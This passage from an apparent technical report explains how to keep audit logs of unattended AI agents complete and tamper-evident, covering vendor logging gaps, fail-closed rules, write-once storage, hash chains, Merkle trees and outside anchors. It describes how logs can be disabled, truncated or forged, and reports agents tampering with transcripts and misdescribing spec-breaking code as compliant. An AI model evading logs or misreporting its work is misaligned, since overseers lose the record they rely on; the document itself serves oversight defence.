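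This follows from the IMO standard, which requires a reserve battery to keep the bridge audio recording for two hours after the ship's power supplies fail. The standard does not require the same for the sensors, many of which would have no power anyway. Investigators could hear alarms and spoken orders from the blackout, but they needed other evidence to tell whether the rudder moved when ordered. They eventually traced the first blackout to a loose wire in the ship's electrical system, which no bridge recording could have identified.

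The Jeju recorders stopped at the same time, so anyone who opened the files could see the gap. A partial gap like the Dali's is easier to overlook because the log keeps growing. An agent's log can keep filling with tool calls after the reasoning summaries have stopped, or contain every request but lack the database's own record of what it executed. A single "recording" light for the whole log would have stayed on throughout the Dali's blackout, so each source needs its own entries showing when it was last heard from, when it stopped and when it came back.

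The people on the Dali's bridge at least knew that the lights had gone out. An empty reasoning field gives no such warning.

### What the recorder keeps when the crew is gone

Two rules govern when a cockpit recorder runs. Under the equipment rule, it starts when the aircraft receives power and stops when the aircraft loses power or someone switches the recorder off. The operating rule, section 91.609, requires it to run from the crew's checklist before the flight to the end of their final checklist. An airline can comply with section 91.609 and have no recording of what mechanics did to the aircraft overnight.

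Leaving the recorder on is not enough, because in the Alaska Airlines case it kept running after the flight and overwrote the useful part of the recording. An agent log should start and stop with the session, regardless of who is logged in. It also needs enough storage that entries from quiet hours don't overwrite those from busy ones. If the sales firm's log had run only while the manager was present, it would have ended at 18:10, eight hours before the merge.

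The IMO's standard relies on bridge microphones, which on an uncrewed ship would mostly pick up alarms and machinery, because the people making the decisions sit in a remote control centre ashore. To explain a collision, investigators would need the operators' conversations, what was on their screens, the commands they sent and the state of the link to the ship. They would also need the ship's own record of which commands arrived, since a command sent on time could arrive late or not at all. The IMO's timetable set May 2026 for adopting a voluntary code on autonomous ships, and 2032 for a binding one to take effect.

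An unattended agent is in much the same position. The person responsible may be asleep or watching 40 sessions on a dashboard that shows one line for each. The dashboard's contents belong in the log because they determine what the person could have noticed.

Few agent logs record whether a person was there, but road vehicles offer a model for doing so. United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in a lane while a driver stays available to take over. It requires a data storage system that logs the time whenever the automation switches on or off or asks the driver to take control, along with the reason for each request. One of the listed reasons is that the driver is absent or not wearing a seat belt.

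This record shows little more than who was in control. It does not show what the car's software detected or why it braked. The regulation is also written for a car with someone in the driver's seat. In a fully driverless taxi, a request for help goes to a remote assistant or to nobody, so a useful record has to include who received the request, how long they took to answer and what the vehicle did in the meantime. The same details should be recorded when an agent asks for approval at 02:10, though a database merge can usually wait longer for an answer than a taxi in the middle of a junction.

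## Why logging stops when people leave, and how to keep it running

A log can stop unintentionally when people leave. At the sales firm, any part of the log that depended on the manager's login, her laptop or her answers to approval requests would end or lose detail after she went home at 18:10. Tests tend to miss this because the tester is usually logged in and watching.

### Recording tied to a login

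Linux has a built-in audit system that can record events such as file deletions and program launches. When a person logs in, the system assigns them a login identity, and every program they start inherits it, even after they switch to another account. A service that starts with the machine has no login identity. Many widely copied rule sets record events only from programs with an ordinary user's login identity, so they skip these services. This keeps the log short, since background services change files all day and administrators mostly want to know what people have done.

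Some audit rules record only commands that have a person's login identity, so whether they cover an agent depends on how it started. If a manager starts the agent from her own terminal, its commands have her login identity, and the system records them even while she is asleep. If the firm then turns the agent into a background service, the same rules skip the same commands without showing an error. The log then has entries for staff but none for the agent, just as it would if the agent had done nothing.

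Shell history has a similar limit because Bash, the usual command-line program on Linux, by default keeps a history only for interactive shells, the kind a person types into. A harness often starts a new non-interactive shell for each command, so the history file may contain all of the manager's commands but none of the agent's.

Hosted products can depend on a login too. Microsoft states that automatic monitoring in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, covers only sessions in which the user has signed in. The monitoring also leaves out agents that serve several organisations and agents with names longer than 42 characters, so a firm could lose the record of an agent by giving it a longer name.

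### Detail that someone must switch on

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can send events live to a firm's collector, the server that receives and stores log entries. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, it sends nothing until an administrator enters the collector's address. Current versions then send only metadata by default, such as the name of each tool and whether it succeeded. To log prompts, responses and tool inputs as well, the administrator must also deploy a setting to each user's device. Some older versions send this content when the setting is absent, so one firm's log may contain some entries with it and some without.

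Changes to these settings may not reach a session that is already running. According to Anthropic's monitoring reference, Cowork loads the collector's address when a session starts and applies the text setting only when the desktop app restarts. If an administrator turns on full capture at 18:05, a session already running may continue overnight without it.

When a session runs on a user's computer, the program that sends the events normally runs there too and uses the same network connection. Entries can also be lost overnight if the manager's laptop disconnects from the company's private network. The agent can still reach Anthropic's servers over the ordinary internet, but the events may no longer reach a collector inside the company.

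Scheduled jobs and sub-agents may have different settings from the session that a person tested. Cowork's scheduled tasks run in Anthropic's cloud even when the user's computer is asleep, possibly with nobody watching. The setting that adds text to the event stream does not apply to these tasks, so they send only metadata. Dispatch, an Anthropic feature that starts tasks on a user's computer, can start both Cowork tasks and sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, but Cowork's collector settings cover only the Cowork tasks.

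### Approvals, credentials and disks

A harness may write its most detailed entries when it asks a person for approval. In the overnight example, the manager accepted a standing rule at 18:04, so the agent could merge the accounts without asking. If the harness logged only approval requests, its last entry would be from 18:04, and the agent would appear to have been idle after that. Cowork avoids this by recording whether a user approved or rejected each action, or whether the action went ahead automatically under existing permissions. A reviewer can then count the actions that went ahead without a person's decision.

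Logging also needs upkeep, such as renewing credentials, that someone may normally do during the day. A collector usually accepts entries only from a sender with a valid credential. If the credential expires at midnight, the collector rejects all later entries, while the agent keeps working because its tasks use other credentials. This failure is fairly easy to recognise afterwards, because every sender that used the credential stops appearing in the log at the same moment and the collector's error log fills with rejected connections.

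A full disk can look similar, except that the entries resume once somebody frees some space. On Linux, administrators can set the audit service to suspend recording while the machine keeps running, delete the oldest log files to make room, or shut the machine down. A firm that has never checked this setting is relying on the default. Agent logs can fill a disk sooner than administrators expect, because the complete input to each model call is often very long.

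### Microsoft 365 Copilot's missing file records

In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had opened it. Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and its audit log is supposed to list the files it uses. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that a user could cause the omission by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have read confidential documents this way. The omission could also happen by accident, and Korman found it while trying to generate ordinary log entries for a product test.

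The accounts differ on how much was missing. Pistachio describes an empty log, while Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes audit events with some of their contents missing. The second account suggests the log recorded the conversation but not the file. If so, the gap would be harder to notice than a missing conversation.

This gap appeared with a person at the keyboard, so the user's absence didn't cause it. But the underlying mistake may be much the same as in the login rules. Whether a file access was logged apparently depended on how Copilot presented its answer, when every access should have been logged.

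Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August. It did not issue a CVE, the public identifier that lets security teams track a flaw, and told him it had no plans to inform customers. Pistachio adds that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. By 22 August, Office 365 IT Pros was reporting that the records again contained details of files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. Microsoft's documentation now describes audit records as including the files and other resources that Copilot opened. Logs from before the fix may still be incomplete, so a firm that keeps them should attach a note about the gap. Otherwise someone may later take a file's absence from those logs as evidence that Copilot never opened it.

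### Claude Cowork's place outside the audit logs

In March 2026, Anthropic warned in *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* that Cowork activity did not appear in its audit logs, data exports or Compliance API, the interface through which a firm's reviewers retrieve records. Cowork kept conversation histories on users' computers, where administrators could not manage or export them centrally. Anthropic told firms that needed audit trails for compliance not to use Cowork for regulated work. The live event stream was already available, but Anthropic said it did not replace audit logging.

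Most of that gap has since closed. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta that returned transcripts of both products' sessions. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a vendor's guide updated on 14 September, says that the coverage became generally available on 26 August but that the separate audit-log export still contained no Cowork events. A firm that checked only the export could reasonably but wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no record of its Cowork sessions.

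Coverage still depends on where a session runs and how the user or program signed in, as Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains.

| Session | Does the Compliance API return a transcript? |
|---|---|
| Cowork or Claude Code on a user's computer, signed in with an Enterprise account | Yes, if the firm has enabled the API and has no zero-retention arrangement for the session |
| Cowork scheduled task in Anthropic's cloud | Yes, but without the task's name or schedule |
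| Claude Code scheduled task in Anthropic's cloud | No |
| Claude Code with an API key, or through another company's cloud platform | No |

An API key lets a program run without a person signing in, so firms often use one for automated jobs. A developer could test a Claude Code job while signed in, find its transcript in the Compliance API, and then move the job to an API key so it could run at night. The Compliance API would return no transcripts of those night runs.

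The transcripts are also incomplete even when coverage is working. Anthropic makes them from the requests that reach its servers, so they show what the agent asked a tool to do and what came back, but not what else happened on the computer. They omit the model's reasoning and the system prompt. By default, they cut off each tool input at 10,000 bytes, though a reviewer can ask for up to about a megabyte. If the user's computer closes the connection before a response is complete, as may happen when someone shuts a laptop, the transcript leaves out the whole response, including any part the user had already received.

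Firms should keep dated copies of the vendor's documentation, because coverage changes quickly and an investigator needs to know which rule applied when a session ran. Harmonic Security's September guide says that no local sessions were captured for organisations with settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* now says that Anthropic captures these organisations' Cowork sessions, and that the Compliance API returns the most recent 30 days. The API does not list sessions that ended before capture began, so turning it on later will not retrieve them.

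### Starting the recorder with the agent

The recorder should start whenever the agent starts, whether a person or a program launched it. On Linux, a firm can write audit rules that match the account the agent runs under, rather than the login identity. The agent should have that account to itself, or its log entries will be mixed with those of other programs.

A stronger arrangement is to send every model call and database command through a gateway that writes the log entry and holds the credentials. An agent that bypasses the gateway has no credentials to act with. Sub-agents and scheduled jobs should use the same gateway, so nobody has to remember to turn on recording for each one.

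Anthropic captures local sessions by recording requests as they reach its servers. This needs no extra software on the user's computer, so recording continues when the user goes home. But it works only while the user is signed in with the right kind of account.

### Writing the intended action before it runs

The harness should record each tool call under a unique number, wait for storage to confirm the entry, run the call, and then record the result under the same number. If a crash leaves a call with no result, an investigator knows that the action may have happened and can check whether it did.

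Confirmation that an entry has reached the disk matters because an operating system often holds new data in memory before writing it there. A power failure in that interval can erase an entry that the harness treated as written. Database engines have long dealt with the same problem by writing each change to a log before applying it. Waiting for confirmation usually takes milliseconds, while a model may take seconds to choose its next action.

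Cowork's event stream logs a permission decision when the decision is made, and a tool's result after the tool finishes. If a call never finishes, the logged decision may be its only record, and by default that record does not include the command's arguments.

If the log shows an action without a result when the agent restarts, running the action again may cause the receiving system to carry it out twice. The harness should first use the action's number to check whether the receiving system completed it. If the harness can't find out, it should hold the action for a person to review.

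### Buffering on the local machine

A network fault should delay log entries without losing them. The harness can write each entry to a buffer on a local disk, and a separate program can forward copies to the collector. The program should delete the local copy only after the collector confirms it has stored the entry. The buffer should serve only as temporary storage, because an agent that controls the machine may be able to alter it.

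The buffer has to be large enough for the longest period in which nobody will fix the collector. If an agent takes 20 actions a minute and each entry is 50 kilobytes, the buffer grows by about a megabyte a minute, or 350 megabytes between 02:10 and 08:00. Most machines can hold that easily. If every entry contained a complete two-megabyte model input, the same period would need 14 gigabytes, and the firm would have to reserve space for it.

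Each entry also needs a sequence number so the collector can detect missing entries once the buffer has emptied. When a Cowork session resumes after sitting idle or after the app restarts, it keeps its session identifier but restarts its event numbering. A program that looks only for missing numbers could wrongly treat the second event 12 as a duplicate of the first and discard it. The recorder should therefore number its restarts too.

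Firms that fetch records from a vendor can also lose some because of how they time their requests. Anthropic's Compliance API lets a program request local sessions active since a given time. New activity takes a short while to appear, so a program that always uses the exact time of its previous request can permanently miss a session that ended just before that request. Anthropic recommends setting the start time a few minutes before the previous request and discarding the duplicates.

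### Heartbeat records

A heartbeat record is an entry that the recorder writes at fixed intervals, even when nothing happens. Without heartbeats, an hour with no entries could mean that the agent was idle or that the recorder had failed. If the recorder writes a heartbeat every minute, a reader can distinguish the two cases, and a program can check for missing heartbeats while the staff are asleep.

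The program that checks for heartbeats should run on a different machine from the recorder, because a machine that has failed can't send an alert. The collector should check for heartbeats from each session, and the harness should wait for the collector to acknowledge them. One late heartbeat often means only a brief network delay, so it is sensible to wait until two or three are late before acting.

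A heartbeat containing only the status "running" is weak evidence that logging still works, because the recorder can keep running after it stops receiving tool calls. A more useful heartbeat includes the number of actions since the last heartbeat, the time of the latest entry from each source, the space left in the buffer and the current logging mode. If the harness log shows 20 actions in a minute and the database log shows none, one of the sources may be faulty, or the agent may have spent that minute reading files. Planted test events can show which explanation is correct.

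### Departures and changes of logging mode

The harness should add an entry when a session becomes unattended, for example when the manager's connection closes or she has typed nothing for ten minutes. A reader can then tell that a person was nearby and might have stopped the action that went ahead under a standing rule at 18:06, but that nobody was there to stop the merge at 02:10.

Any change to the logging itself needs an entry too. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes what can happen without one. In August 2025, Datadog, the monitoring company where Knowles works, created a Copilot Studio agent, changed its settings and waited a day for the audit log to catch up. Four kinds of change left no record. Someone with editing rights could have removed the agent's sign-in requirement, turned off its conversation logging, published the new version and then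 extracted data from it as an anonymous user. Neither the changed settings nor the conversation used to extract the data would have been logged.

Microsoft fixed the logging of all four event types by October 2025, and Datadog confirmed the repair. When Datadog repeated the test in November, two of them were missing again, including the one that records changes to conversation logging. Microsoft developed another fix, but in March 2026 Datadog found that the events still appeared inconsistently, while Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. A safeguard of this kind needs more than one successful test.

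The recorder should log the mode each session is actually using and who last changed it. The organisation's central settings page can be misleading because a running session may still be using the old configuration.

### A second person to turn logging off

Turning off an unattended agent's log should require two people. One administrator can request it, and another can approve it from a separate account. The agent should not have access to either account. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, includes a similar optional control for moving or deleting audit records, and the same reasoning applies to turning off logging.

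This rule can cause trouble at night, when only one person may be on call. If the log is filling a disk that a critical service needs, that person may have to act alone. The firm could let a single administrator reduce the level of detail for an hour, after which full recording would resume automatically. A second administrator would be alerted as soon as the change was made. If nobody is available, the log stays on, which is the right default.

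### Failing closed

All these measures can fail, so the firm has to decide in advance whether the agent may continue without a log. Logging can fail closed, which stops the agent, or fail open, which lets the agent continue but leaves a gap in the log.

Control AU-5 in NIST SP 800-53 covers logging failures, including software errors and full storage. Its basic form requires an organisation to alert chosen people within a chosen time, then take further actions of its choice. NIST's examples of those actions include shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records and ceasing to produce new ones. An organisation can therefore comply with the basic control by sending an alert and letting the system run unrecorded. If an agent works at night, restoring its logging may then depend on whether the alert wakes someone.

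AU-5 also has stricter optional parts. One requires a warning when log storage reaches a chosen share of its capacity, so that staff can act before it is full. Another requires fail-closed logging: if logging fails, the system must shut down fully, shut down partially or run in a reduced mode, unless the organisation has another way of logging. A backup recorder can therefore allow the system to keep running normally. NIST does not include the shutdown option in any of its standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems, which suggests that it did not consider shutdown suitable as a general rule.

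Stopping an agent when its logging fails can do much more harm than losing the log entries. Suppose an agent sorts incoming messages for a hospital's on-call doctors. If it stops at 02:10 because a log server has failed, an urgent message may sit unread. A fail-closed rule also lets an attacker stop the service by filling a disk or disconnecting the collector. But if the agent fails open, the same attacker can keep it acting with no record, which may be worse.

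The choice can differ from one action to another. When the log fails, the hospital's agent could keep delivering messages to the duty doctor in the order they arrive, but stop deleting messages or changing patients' records. The sales firm's agent could keep reading the customer table but stop merging rows. The choice should depend on whether someone can undo the action later and how much harm a delay would do. A customer merge is hard to undo without a record and can wait until morning, so it should fail closed.

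The halt has to be safe. If the harness kills a database command halfway through, it may leave the data in a worse state than if the command had finished or never started. The harness should normally let the current call finish, start no new ones, and save a closing entry with the reason for the stop wherever it still can. It should also stop any sub-agents, which might otherwise keep running without their parent's supervision.

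Some products fail closed, meaning they block the action when a check fails, in related situations. Anthropic says that when Cowork is set to approve actions automatically, it denies a tool call if the program that checks the call cannot run or returns no usable result. Harmonic Security reports that, since late August 2026, Claude Code sessions on company-managed computers do not start if the company's settings file is unreadable. These rules cover permissions and configuration, not logging, so a buyer should ask what the agent does when it cannot reach the log collector, and test the answer by disconnecting the collector.

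### A collector that fails at 02:10

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute, its log collector fails at 02:10, and staff return at 08:00. The collector is down for 350 minutes, long enough for the agent to take 7,000 actions.

| Rule | Actions missing from the log | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open, no local buffer | 7,000 | Continues all night |
| Halt after three missed one-minute heartbeats, no local buffer | About 60 | Stops at about 02:13 |
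| Fail closed, no local buffer | None | Stops at 02:10 |
| Fail closed, with a local buffer | None, if the buffer survives | Continues until the buffer is full |

The heartbeat rule loses less than one percent of the entries that failing open would lose, but those few can include the most important ones. In the sales firm's case, the agent merged the customer accounts seven seconds after 02:10, so the entry that mattered most would be lost. Shorter intervals would help a little. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, the agent would stop after three misses, or half a minute, and about ten actions would go unrecorded. But it would also stop for every network fault that lasted that long.

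Strict fail-closed logging would have kept the merge from running unrecorded, but it would also have stopped nearly six hours of work. That does little harm when the work is merging duplicate customers. A similar stoppage would do much more harm at the hospital, which would need its simpler method of delivering messages ready before the failure.

The local buffer removes most of the conflict, because the harness can confirm each entry on its own disk and continue without the collector. The strict rule then applies only when the buffer fails too. But the only copy of every entry since 02:10 is on the machine where the agent is working, so a disk fault or a tampering agent could destroy them all. The firm could limit this risk by letting the agent rely on the buffer alone for at most, say, 15 minutes. After that, the agent could still read data but would have to wait for the collector before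 changing any.

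## Keeping the log where the agent cannot change it

Many agents always keep their only log on a machine where they can run commands. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most write their log to a simple text file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite.

### Separating the log from the agent

The agent's credentials should give it no access to the log. At the sales firm, the agent works through the account crm-batch, so that account should be unable to read, change or delete the log store. A separate program, the log writer, should hold the only credentials for adding entries, and those credentials should not let it change existing ones. Linux can make a file append-only, but an administrator can turn that setting off, so the setting doesn't stop an agent that has gained administrator rights.

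The log writer should also run outside the agent's container, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. An agent in the same container may be able to stop the writer or steal its credentials. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system whose runtime builds each log entry in protected memory, outside the agent. The runtime records events such as the agent's start, its calls to models and tools, and the permission decisions.

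Log entries should leave the machine quickly. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a design that records file access, network connections and program launches from inside the operating system's kernel and, by default, sends a signed bundle of evidence to a separate verifier every second. An agent that took over the machine could destroy only about the last second of evidence, although it could falsify later records.

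A record outside the agent's reach also lets researchers check agents' claims about their own work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment on cheating in coding tasks that kept its record of every action outside the container. The researchers checked some of the agents' accounts for concealment, and more than a fifth of those described code that broke the specification as if it followed it. The paper contrasts this set-up with the July incident, in which at least 20 percent of agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

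Finally, a copy of the log should go to storage run by a different administrator. Otherwise an agent that gains administrator rights, as some did in July, could alter every copy. A second administrator also protects the log from the firm's own staff, such as whoever gave the overnight agent permission to change the customer table, who might want to hide the entry recording it. The two administrators should sign in through different systems, so that someone with one stolen password cannot open both copies.

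### Write-once storage

Write-once storage accepts new data but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Older systems used discs that a laser could mark only once, while cloud services enforce the rule in software. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for agents, lists editable storage without integrity checks as a common mistake and recommends the Object Lock feature in compliance mode.

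In compliance mode, not even the account's owner can delete a locked file or shorten its lock. Governance mode lets administrators with a special permission override the lock, so a firm should check which mode it is using. Closing the account still deletes the data, which is another reason to keep the copy in an account that the agent's administrators do not control.

The lock protects a file only after the writer has uploaded it. If the writer collects a night's entries and uploads them at 08:00, they are unprotected until then, so the writer should upload small files throughout the night. A password uploaded by mistake will stay in the store until the lock expires.

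An outsider cannot tell from a copy of the log whether the firm had the lock switched on. Hashes let the outsider check the records for changes.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on all the records before it. If H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data, the hash of record i is:

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || record_i)`

The first record has no predecessor, so the format supplies a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS" for this value and hashes with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit hash.

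A toy hash shows how the chain exposes a change. Each record's hash is calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the number in the record and keeping the last three digits. The first record uses zero as the previous hash. If someone later changes the count of merged rows in record 2 from 4,112 to 305, recalculating the chain gives hashes that differ from the stored ones from record 2 onward.

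| Record | Original number | Original hash | Number after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible duplicates found | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2. Rows merged | 4,112 | 412 | 305 | 605 |
| 3. Postcodes corrected | 957 | 729 | 957 | 712 |
| 4. Emails scheduled | 2,056 | 655 | 2,056 | 128 |

The original sum for record 2 is 31 × 300 + 4,112 = 13,412, which gives a hash of 412. After the change, the sum is 9,605, which gives 605. If the forger leaves the stored hashes alone, a checking program calculates 605, finds 412 in the log and reports record 2 as the first mismatch. If the forger also changes that hash to 605, record 3 fails the check, because its stored hash of 729 was calculated from 412. To hide the change, the forger has to replace every hash from record 2 to the end.

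A computer can do this for a night's records in well under a second. The forged chain is consistent, but its final hash is 128, so anyone who kept the original final hash, 655, can tell that the log has changed. The chain offers little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole log unless a copy of the latest hash is kept somewhere else.

The toy hash is weak because changing 4,112 to 5,112 would leave the hash at 412. Nobody has publicly shown two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

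### Keys that change after every record

The writer can make forgery harder by signing each record with a secret key. But the key normally sits on the writer's machine, so an attacker who takes over that machine can sign forged versions of old records too. In 1999 the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a design that limits this damage. The writer uses a new key for each record, derives it from the previous key and then destroys the previous one:

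`k_{i+1} = H(k_i)`

The writer uses key k_i to calculate a tag, a short code that nobody can produce without that key, for record i. A separate, trusted machine keeps a copy of the first key, so it can derive all the later keys and check every tag.

Suppose an attacker takes over the writer at 03:00, just before it writes record 1,107. The attacker finds the current key and can derive all the later ones, so they can forge any entry from then on. But altering the 02:10 merge in record 932 would require key 932, and nobody can feasibly reverse the hash function to recover it. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity.

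The attacker could still delete everything after record 931, and the log would seem to stop just before the merge. The attacker could not continue the log from there, because the next record would also need key 932. Missing heartbeats would suggest that something was wrong but would not show what the deleted records contained.

The old keys also have to be unrecoverable. A backup of the writer's machine may contain them. If the writer ran in the agent's container, a reset to an earlier state, like those in July, could restore a key the writer had destroyed.

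### Merkle trees

To check one record against the last hash of a chain, an auditor needs the record, the hash before it and every later record. That is slow for a long log and exposes data that the auditor may have no right to see. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, needs far less. The writer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. For four records, the steps are:

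`a = H(record 1), b = H(record 2), c = H(record 3), d = H(record 4)`

`e = H(a || b), f = H(c || d)`

`root = H(e || f)`

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the firm gives the auditor that record and the hashes a and f. The auditor calculates b from the record, e from a and b, and the root from e and f, then compares the result with a root that someone independent has kept. A log of four records needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 records therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

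Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed this method for tamper-evident logs. *Right to History* (2026) recounts that they showed a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. Novak's lawyer could use such a proof to check, without seeing the rest of the log, that nobody had altered the merge record after the sales firm published the root.

Merkle trees are already widely used in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. These logs also provide consistency proofs, which let an auditor who kept yesterday's root confirm that today's log contains all of yesterday's records, unchanged and in the same order, with new ones added only at the end. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the idea to a hypothetical agent that checks invoices. If the operator later alters the list of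 problems the agent found, one of the two kinds of proof will fail when an outside auditor checks it.

### False, missing and cut-off records

These methods protect a record only after the writer has received it. A hash chain would not have detected that the tool calls in July were false, and would have preserved them like any other record.

Signatures and hashes also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this by comparing two cases. In the first, an agent did only what its log lists. In the second, it also took a forbidden action that never reached the log. The signatures and hashes are identical in both cases, so they cannot support a claim that the agent broke no rules. The paper cites a preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the harness kept about itself flagged none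 of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. This is only one preprint, but its result fits the proof and suggests that moving the log outside the harness should come before adding cryptography.

A hash chain also leaves the last record exposed, because no later record can reveal a change to it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain revealed the changes at every position except the last. When the recorder also sealed each batch of 100 records in a Merkle tree, it detected the changes at all ten. However, an attacker who can also delete the sealed batches can still shorten the log, and according to the paper, detecting this requires a copy on another machine.

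*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a security system for agents that work across several organisations. The system's signed, hash-chained log has the same limitation, since it reveals altered entries but not entries deleted from the end.

### Outside anchors and independent witnesses

An anchor is a copy of the log's latest hash, kept in a place that the log's operator cannot change. The firm could, for example, send the hash to its auditor every five minutes. Anyone who later rewrote the log would have to produce a version that matched every hash the auditor held. The records stay with the firm, so anchoring reveals no customer data.

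Anchoring does not protect records written since the last anchor. If an agent writes 20 records a minute, one for each action, and its log is anchored every 100 records, up to five minutes of work can be unprotected. The firm could shorten this period by anchoring before any action that is hard to undo, such as the merge.

Without an anchor, a firm could also keep two versions of its log and show each to a different auditor. Both versions would pass every internal check. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten such forks. Neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree revealed any of them, but a comparison with the anchored hashes revealed all ten.

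They recommend different anchors for different disputes. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage enough for internal audits. Two companies that already agree on whom to trust can use a public transparency log or a timestamping authority, a service that signs a hash together with the time. A blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, is useful when the parties have not agreed on whom to trust.

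Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 records, 100 at a time, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures depend on assumed fees and currency prices. The researchers did not build the alternatives, so they cannot show that a blockchain is better value. The sales firm has no obvious need for one, because a timestamping authority would be simpler.

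If the firm loses the records, the anchored hash proves that a log existed but cannot restore it. An operator could also delay the next anchor to gain time to alter the log, so someone outside the firm should watch for late anchors.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes using the services that an agent contacts as independent witnesses. Each service signs a receipt for the interaction, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. Even an agent that controls its own machine cannot forge the service's signature or withdraw the receipt. The scheme works only with services that agree to issue receipts, and a service could still record the event wrongly.

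| Problem | What an anchor adds | What a witness adds |
|---|---|---|
| The record was false when written | It stops the operator from changing the false record later | A second account that may contradict it |
| The event was never written | Nothing | Possibly a receipt for the event |
| Someone cut off the end of the log | Proof that the log once continued, up to the last anchor | Receipts for some of the deleted actions |

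Special hardware can reduce the risk that the operator switches off or replaces the recorder. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine. *AI Identity* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which such a processor gives an outsider cryptographic proof that this area is running specific, unmodified code. Omega's users can use remote attestation to check that a log came from a genuine copy of Omega.

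Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls in such an area. An outsider could then check that the gateway was a published version with its recorder intact. They have not built this, and they warn that an agent might still bypass the gateway, or an attacker might steal the attestation key.

### What verifiable logs cost to run

Tests so far suggest that hashing adds very little delay, although developers sometimes worry that cryptography will slow an agent down.

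| System | What the researchers timed | Time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Recording one event with the hash chain, Merkle tree and anchoring | 48 microseconds (median) | 20 microseconds for a plain log |
| AuditWeave | Recording one event with a hash chain | 22 microseconds | 0.24 microseconds to add an entry to a list in memory |
| ATI | All security checks on one request, including identity and permissions | 174 microseconds | No checks |

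*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash chain makes recording 93 times slower than the simplest alternative, but a single step by a model or tool often takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, thousands of times longer than the recording. If the overnight agent took 7,000 actions, the Agent Flight Recorder would need about 3.6 megabytes at 512 bytes per event, plus space for the text of prompts and results.

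About one event in a hundred takes much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the Agent Flight Recorder then has to seal a batch and sign a blockchain transaction. Recording all 7,000 actions would take about 2.4 seconds, most of it spent sealing and signing the 70 batches. The agent doesn't have to wait for that step if another process does it.

The developers of each system ran these tests themselves, mostly with artificial workloads. Bindschaedler and colleagues also tried five real runs of a coding agent, but these contained only 38 events. The Agent Flight Recorder's times exclude network delays, and Nguyen and Husain ran their tests in a simulation. In practice, sending each entry to a separate machine and waiting for confirmation will probably take much longer than hashing it.

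### Audits and the incentive to conceal

An agent that expects an audit may behave better, or it may try harder to hide what it does. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) model this choice mathematically in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* In their model, the provider writes the agent's training objective, including the penalty for a violation, and commits in advance to a probability of auditing. The agent knows this probability and chooses whatever best serves its objective. It can take the authorised action, or it can take an unauthorised one and decide how much to conceal. Concealment reduces how well the agent does on its objective, but it also lowers the chance that an audit will find the evidence.

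In this model, more frequent audits deter some violations, but agents that still break the rules conceal more, so auditors can catch a smaller share of the remaining violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors check 5 percent of sessions and find 80 percent of the violations in them, or 4 percent of all violations. If they check 10 percent of sessions but better concealment means they find only 20 percent of the violations in them, they catch 2 percent of the total. A firm that saw fewer violations after adding audits could not tell from that number alone whether its agents were behaving better or hiding more.

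The model also shows how many audits the provider needs. Let p be the chance of an audit, g the agent's gain from the violation, c the cost of concealing it, d the chance that an audit still finds it, and S the penalty. In simplified form, the audits deter the agent if:

`p ≥ (g - c) / (d × S)`

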